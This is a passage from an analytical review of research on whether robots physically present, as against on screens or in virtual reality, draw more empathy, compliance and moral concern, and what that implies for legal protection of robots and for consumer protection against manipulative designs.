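Another problem was that the two versions of the test were not equally difficult. Children tended to put purple aliens on the purple planet before they had learned anything, and this habit gave more right answers on one version than on the other. Children who started with the easier version improved by half a point, and those who started with the harder one by almost four. Half the children took the versions in each order, but the extra variation would still make it harder to detect a difference between the robots.

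Unlike the test scores, the children's behaviour tended to favour the physical robot. They immediately made 89.5% of the moves it suggested and 77.7% of those the animated robot suggested, though this difference was not significant (p = .13). They also looked at the physical robot for significantly longer, 9.4 seconds per minute against 7.5, but this evidently did not bring a detectable gain in learning. These results don't directly contradict the puzzle experiment by Leyzberg and colleagues, because they taught adults and compared a robot in the room with a video of it.

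### Distress without a robot in the room

People can react strongly to a machine or character that isn't physically present. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater and colleagues, 2006) repeated a 1960s study in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger electric shocks. In the new version, the stranger was an animated woman in immersive virtual reality who protested more as the shocks grew stronger. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real, but the 23 who could see and hear her still tended to respond in their feelings, behaviour and bodily reactions as if the situation were real. This tendency was weaker among the 11 who communicated with her only by text.

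People can also respond emotionally to a robot they see only on video. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Pleo, a toy dinosaur robot, being treated kindly in one and tortured in the other. The torture video produced more physiological arousal and more negative feelings, and participants expressed concern for the robot.

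The two experiments show that distress doesn't require physical presence, but neither included the same mistreatment of a robot in the room. People might have been more distressed with the robot in front of them, as Seo's small experiment on memory loss suggests.

### What might explain the variation

*Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a paper in which Esterwood and three colleagues argue that researchers should ask when presence matters, for whom and for what. They expect it to matter for handing over objects, moving through a shared space and facing physical risk. A person may well feel differently about an industrial robot arm that could hit them. Lionel Robert, one of the four, suggests that presence may matter less for spoken cues and persuasion, but adds that "we really do not know yet".

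There is little evidence so far on how the type of task affects the results. Liang and Nejat found an average advantage for the copresent robot of 1.01 standard deviations when it gathered information, 0.96 when it prompted people to do things and 0.69 when it coached or taught them. These averages did not differ significantly, and each comes from three to five studies. Results also varied greatly within each kind of task, so task type, at least in these broad categories, explains little. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* reports that neither the field of application nor the person's role in the interaction explained the variation in acceptance.

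The kind of substitute may matter more than the meta-analyses suggest. For social presence, the average correlation was −0.25 for screens but almost exactly zero for virtual reality. Neither average was significant, but that doesn't show that screens and virtual reality have the same effect, although it is part of why Esterwood and colleagues conclude that the type of substitute is unlikely to matter. Virtual reality can make a robot seem to stand nearby, which might provide some of the effect of physical presence. The four virtual-reality studies are too few to tell (the interval runs from −0.45 to 0.45), and Seo's mixed-reality robot received hardly any more empathy than the one on a screen.

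Touch is a plausible explanation that none of these meta-analyses tested. Liang and Nejat compared spoken interactions with those in which people handled objects or touchscreens and found no significant difference, but handling an object is different from touching a robot or worrying that it might touch you.

The evidence for novelty is better, at least as an influence on attention. In the alien-sorting experiment, children looked at the physical robot for 6.6 seconds per minute in the first third of the lesson and 4.3 in the second. Their attention to the animated robot fell less, and not significantly. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the children lost interest as they got used to the robot's behaviour. The lesson lasted only about five minutes, so a short experiment could measure attention when children find the robot most interesting.

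Novelty doesn't obviously explain how much people like a robot, though. Among participants who talked to Pepper about Katie Banks, those who already knew the robot rated the interaction higher than those who didn't, 4.66 against 3.90 on a five-point scale. But people who already knew Pepper may have been fonder of robots to begin with. Darwesh and colleagues also misreport the degrees of freedom for this comparison, too. Following the same people over weeks would better test whether any advantage of presence lasts.

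## Whether people's reactions give robots a distinct moral or legal standing

### Darling's case for protecting robots

Legal scholars were arguing from people's reactions to robots long before the 2025 meta-analyses. Kate Darling's *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) suggests that people's attachment to robots could justify limited legal protection, modelled on laws against animal abuse. Darling doesn't claim that robots can suffer, and her examples describe how people react to them. In one, a colonel called off a test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them, because it was unbearable to watch the robot drag itself along on its last leg. In another, owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, felt guilty about putting it back in its box.

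The argument has roughly three premises:

- People bond with social robots. Zuckerman (2013), in *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, a set of notes on one of her talks, lists three reasons: robots are physical, they seem to act on their own, and they mimic expressions that people associate with feelings.
- People want the law to protect what they bond with, whatever it can feel. Many Americans oppose killing horses for meat but not cows, though no biological difference justifies this, and support for saving whales rose sharply once the public heard recordings of their songs.
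- Lawmakers have good reason to act on that wish, either because the feeling itself deserves weight or because cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other.

Presence experiments test the part of the first premise that concerns physicality. The case for protecting robots at all doesn't depend on a comparison with agents on screens, since people could be strongly attached to both. The comparison matters for deciding which machines the law should protect. Darling's tentative definition of a social robot begins with "an embodied object", which leaves out virtual agents. Her grounds would justify leaving them out only if people cared noticeably more about machines with bodies.

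Seo's small experiment gives that some support, but several of Darling's own examples involve no robot in the room. When videos of people "torturing" Pleo, the toy dinosaur, appeared online, some viewers accused the makers of horrible cruelty. Küster and colleagues, in *I saw it on YouTube*, describe similar outrage in 2015 over videos of people kicking and shoving robots made by Boston Dynamics. These viewers were upset about real machines they had seen only on video, so the robots' presence can't explain their reaction, though the fact that the robots had bodies might.

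The second premise describes how people tend to make laws, not how they should make them. Darling seems aware of this. Selinger (2021) asked her in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* whether arbitrary reactions to cute and annoying robots would decide which ones the law protects. She said yes, but added that she wasn't calling this the best path.

If cruelty to robots made people crueller to others, lawmakers would have a stronger reason to protect robots, but presence experiments don't test this. They measure how people treat the robot, not how they treat others afterwards. To test it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to mistreat a robot, mistreat a virtual agent or do neither, and then observe how they treat people or animals, ideally for months. Darling told Selinger that nobody has the answers yet. She also pointed out that nineteenth-century campaigners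 made the same argument for protecting animals without any evidence.

Violence towards animals and violence towards people often occur together, and some US states investigate possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in a household. But a violent person may hurt both, so the correlation doesn't show that one kind of cruelty causes the other. Without a causal effect, the remaining argument is Darling's, taken from Kant, that cruelty to robots reflects badly on a person's character. At the talk Zuckerman attended, Tim Davies objected that the law usually deals with the consequences of behaviour, not character.

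### A toy called Frank

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) later tested what makes people reluctant to hurt a robot, in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*. In the experiment, 101 people watched a Hexbug Nano, a small toy robot that looks like an insect, which either moved around or stayed still. An experimenter then handed each of them a mallet and told them to hit it. Before being told to hit it, some participants read a short story about the robot. In one version, its name was Frank, it was friendly but easily distracted, and its favourite colour was red. In another, it had no name and had behaved oddly ever since it got out of the building.

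The researchers timed how long people hesitated. They counted anyone who refused as hesitating one second longer than the slowest person who struck.

| Robot | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 6.45 seconds | 2.58 seconds |
| Moving | 5.05 seconds | 4.44 seconds |

The story made a clear difference when the robot was still, and this result remains significant after correcting for the researchers' four comparisons. The difference was not significant when the robot moved. Averaged over still and moving robots, each story raised hesitation with a p-value just under .05, but these tests were one-tailed, and the usual two-tailed tests would give about .09. The evidence that stories have an effect is therefore decent for a motionless robot but weak in general.

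Lifelike movement did not increase hesitation overall, which fits poorly with the idea that apparent autonomy makes people bond with machines. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked insects, or that the toy's simple movements were disappointing after the story.

To check that people weren't just afraid of breaking the toy, the researchers gave them a questionnaire on empathic concern, the tendency to feel compassion for others. Those who scored above the median hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, against 3.6 for the rest, so compassion probably played some part. (In reviewing earlier work, the paper reports that people felt more empathy for a virtual robot than a physical one in the experiment by Seo and colleagues. They found the opposite.)

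The robot was physically present in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether presence matters more than framing, but it does show that a few written sentences can change how people treat the same object. If legal protection followed people's feelings, a manufacturer could strengthen a robot's claim to protection by printing a backstory on its packaging.

### Whether robots need their own law

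In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) makes a broader case for treating robots as legally special, identifying three qualities that set robotics apart from the internet. The first is embodiment, by which he mainly means that robots can act on the physical world and so do physical harm. The second is emergence, the tendency of some systems to solve problems in ways nobody predicted. The third is "social valence," meaning that robots feel to people more like living agents than like objects.

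A robot arm can break someone's wrist whether or not anybody likes it, so the point about physical harm doesn't depend on evidence about empathy. Calo's concern is that American law has been lenient towards software because its failures mostly cause people to lose data or money. Courts have limited liability for purely economic losses, and few people would think of suing Microsoft because Word lost their manuscript. Product liability has also generally covered only tangible things, so an encyclopedia that is wrong about which mushrooms are poisonous doesn't count as a defective product. Both limits are harder to maintain when software moves a heavy machine that can injure people.

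Emergence doesn't require a body. Calo's examples include trading algorithms and a Twitter account that automatically generated false statements about television presenters. He thinks the hardest cases will combine unpredictability with physical harm. That seems right, but again for reasons unrelated to how people feel about the machine.

Only social valence depends on people's reactions, and Calo claims that robots have it to a greater degree than perhaps any earlier technology. The studies he cites don't make that comparison. Reeves and Nass studied people treating computers and televisions socially, and in a 1944 experiment people attributed social roles to shapes moving on a screen. If anything, these show how little it takes to get a social reaction. Kahn and colleagues found that people attribute mental states to robots, and Groom and colleagues found that people shared blame and credit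 more with a robot that looked more human. Calo also mentions Pearl, a robot that its makers reportedly had to make more humanlike before patients would take its advice. None of this evidence compares a robot in the room with the same robot on video or with a virtual agent.

It is also unclear how much the law should change even if people are strongly attached to robots. Calo describes a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. In American tort law, people hurt while rescuing their possessions generally can't recover damages from whoever caused the danger, and Calo asks whether that should still hold when attachment to a machine is deep and predictable. But the rule already covers pets, and courts haven't treated owners' attachment to them as reason enough for an exception, though most owners presumably love a cat at least as much as a robot.

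In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Jack Balkin (2015) replies that lawyers shouldn't distinguish sharply between robots and AI agents. He doubts that a technology has essential qualities apart from how people use it. He argues that physical injury stands out to lawyers largely because judges and legislators had already limited liability for other digital harms. A program with no body of its own can crash a market, defame someone or unlock a gate. AI systems may seem alive because they speak, just as robots may because they move, and people have long associated humanity more with speech than with movement.

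Balkin prefers to talk about a "substitution effect", in which people let a machine stand in for a human or an animal for some purposes but not others. A soldier might mourn a robot as a comrade while the army writes it off as equipment. On this account, courts and lawmakers should ask what the machine replaces and who benefits, and a chatbot that replaces a friend raises many of the same questions as a robot that does.

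Calo and Balkin disagree less than it first appears. Calo treats being a robot as a matter of degree, and imagines a projected figure that appears to walk around a room, talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit. He thinks it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that such a system acts on the world. Balkin accepts that physical injury matters. They differ most over whether having a body is a good basis for a legal distinction. On social reactions, Balkin's position is stronger, because the evidence that people respond very differently to bodies and screens is so mixed.

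Recent European law also moves towards treating robots and on-screen agents alike. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. A company can therefore be liable for a defective AI program as well as a defective robot, and the harms covered include medically recognised psychological damage. The preamble justifies the revision by citing new technologies, including AI, and uncertainty about what "product" means. That reasoning doesn't rest on research into how people react to robots, and it would still hold if the presence effect turned out to be large.

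### What sympathy shows about moral status

Many philosophers hold that moral status depends on a being's own properties. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* cites the common view that moral consideration should depend on the ability to feel pleasure and pain. If so, a robot's moral status depends on whether it can feel pleasure or pain, and people's sympathy for it matters only as evidence that it can.

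Seo's experiment shows why people's reactions are poor evidence that robots have a distinct moral standing. An operator hidden in another room controlled both the physical and the simulated NAO through the same interface, with the same script and voice, and the simulation copied even the robot's jittery movements. The gap in empathy therefore can't reflect a difference in the controlling mind, which was human in both cases, and any participants who thought the physical robot had more of a mind were mistaken.

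A body may help to make some future robot sentient, perhaps because the robot would have something to protect or could detect damage to itself. But the argument for this would have to rest on what the body does, not on people's sympathy for it. Sympathy is a more useful guide with animals, since a dog that yelps is usually in pain. A designer can make a robot yelp when it feels no pain, and Seo's team did something similar when they wrote a script in which NAO feared losing its memory.

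The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend relational views, on which moral status arises from how beings relate to one another rather than from whether they are sentient. With Anne Gerdes, they edited *Should Robots Have Standing?* (2022), a collection on the moral and legal status of social robots. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel point out that nobody can observe another being's sentience directly and that there is no agreement on what sentience is. In practice, people treat a neighbour or a dog as someone who matters before they theorise about whether it is sentient. On the relational view, people's responses to a robot help to settle its standing, even though they are poor evidence about its inner life.

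People's responses to robots vary greatly with setting and design, which is a problem for relational views of moral standing. It is hard to believe that a motionless Hexbug gains moral standing when somebody reads a paragraph about its favourite colour, or that NAO matters less on a monitor than on a table. Relational views also have to explain what went wrong when societies felt little for slaves or foreigners. The natural answer is that those people suffered regardless of what anyone felt, but this seems to appeal to their own properties.

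A defender of relational views could say that a relation is more than a momentary reaction because it includes shared history, language and social practices, and that a ten-minute session with a stranger's robot involves little of these. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes presence experiments much less relevant to relational views. It also doesn't obviously favour robots over agents on screens, since someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year has more shared history with it than any of Seo's participants had with NAO.

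### Moral judgements about AIs with and without bodies

Empathy scores and hesitation times are indirect measures of what people think is wrong. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, asked more directly. In their online experiment, 1,163 Americans each read descriptions of 13 pairs of AIs and chose which AI in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm. The AIs' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed an AI's chance of being chosen. The table gives some of these estimates in percentage points. For every feature except bodies, it compares having the feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all.

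| Feature | Increase in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Robot-like body, compared with no body | 6.6 |

A robot-like body made an AI somewhat more likely to be chosen (95% confidence interval: 4.6 to 8.6 points). A human-like body added another 9.3 points, so looking human mattered more than having a body at all. Several kinds of behaviour mattered more than either, and a virtual agent could show all of them.

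This is the best evidence here that a body affects moral judgement, but participants only read about the bodies in phrases in a table. The experiment therefore concerns imagined physical embodiment and has no bearing on physical presence. Participants also had to choose one AI from each pair, so even someone who thought harming either was perfectly fine contributed to the results. And "harm" may suggest kicking a robot but only deleting a program. The researchers asked 20 more people about this, and their reasons mostly concerned what the AIs were like, not what someone might do to them.

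Results for real systems are less clear-cut. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) showed 975 people pictures and short descriptions of 14 AIs and 12 other things, and asked, among other questions, how wrong it would be to harm each one. Every AI scored above a rock and below an ant on moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly. Among the AIs, the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest and a robot dog called Jennie scored highest. Both have bodies, while ChatGPT, which has none, scored between them.

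Ladak, Wilks and colleagues also cite a study in which Lima and colleagues asked people about 11 possible rights for AIs. Most respondents weakly supported protection against cruelty and did not support the other ten. That fits Darling's prediction about which protection people would want first. But according to the 2024 paper, Lima and colleagues found no difference between the rights people gave to "robots" and to "AIs", which doesn't support a law for robots alone.

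People's judgements about what deserves concern could be wrong. The 2024 paper cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argue that designers should make AI systems evoke reactions that match their real moral status. A lovable face may lead people to make pointless sacrifices for a machine that can't suffer, while a plain text box may lead them to ignore a bodiless program that can suffer.

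### Protecting people from persuasive robots

Compliance effects could support a different kind of law, one that protects people from a robot's makers whether or not anyone owes the robot anything. In the interview with Darling, Selinger describes a scenario from the privacy scholar Woody Hartzog in which a family grows fond of a robot vacuum cleaner with a cute face and voice. The robot then starts to splutter, calls the father "Daddy" and says it will die unless he buys a software upgrade. Darling calls the worry about such manipulation urgent and wants consumer protection law to address it before designers learn to make really compelling robots.

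In *From Bot To Robot*, Postnikoff (2018) argues that a physical body lets robots use persuasion, empathy and authority to get people to do things they might otherwise not do. The book experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues fits this claim, but other experiments on compliance have had mixed results.

A general rule against faking distress to sell upgrades wouldn't depend on those results, and it would make as much sense for an app as for a vacuum cleaner. Ladak, Harris and Anthis cite research on Replika, a companion chatbot, whose users felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted it. A company could therefore exploit attachment without building a robot, and a rule that covered only machines with bodies wouldn't prevent that.

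Physical presence would matter if lawmakers wanted stricter rules for robots on top of the general one. US federal rules on human salespeople offer a rough precedent. They give buyers three days to cancel many sales made in their own homes, partly because a person on the doorstep is harder to refuse than an advertisement. A robot in the living room might deserve the same suspicion. To find out, lawmakers would need experiments on spending in homes where people have lived with a robot for a while. Researchers have so far mostly asked people to throw away books, reconsider their answers about shapes or pose for photographs, none of which required them to spend money.
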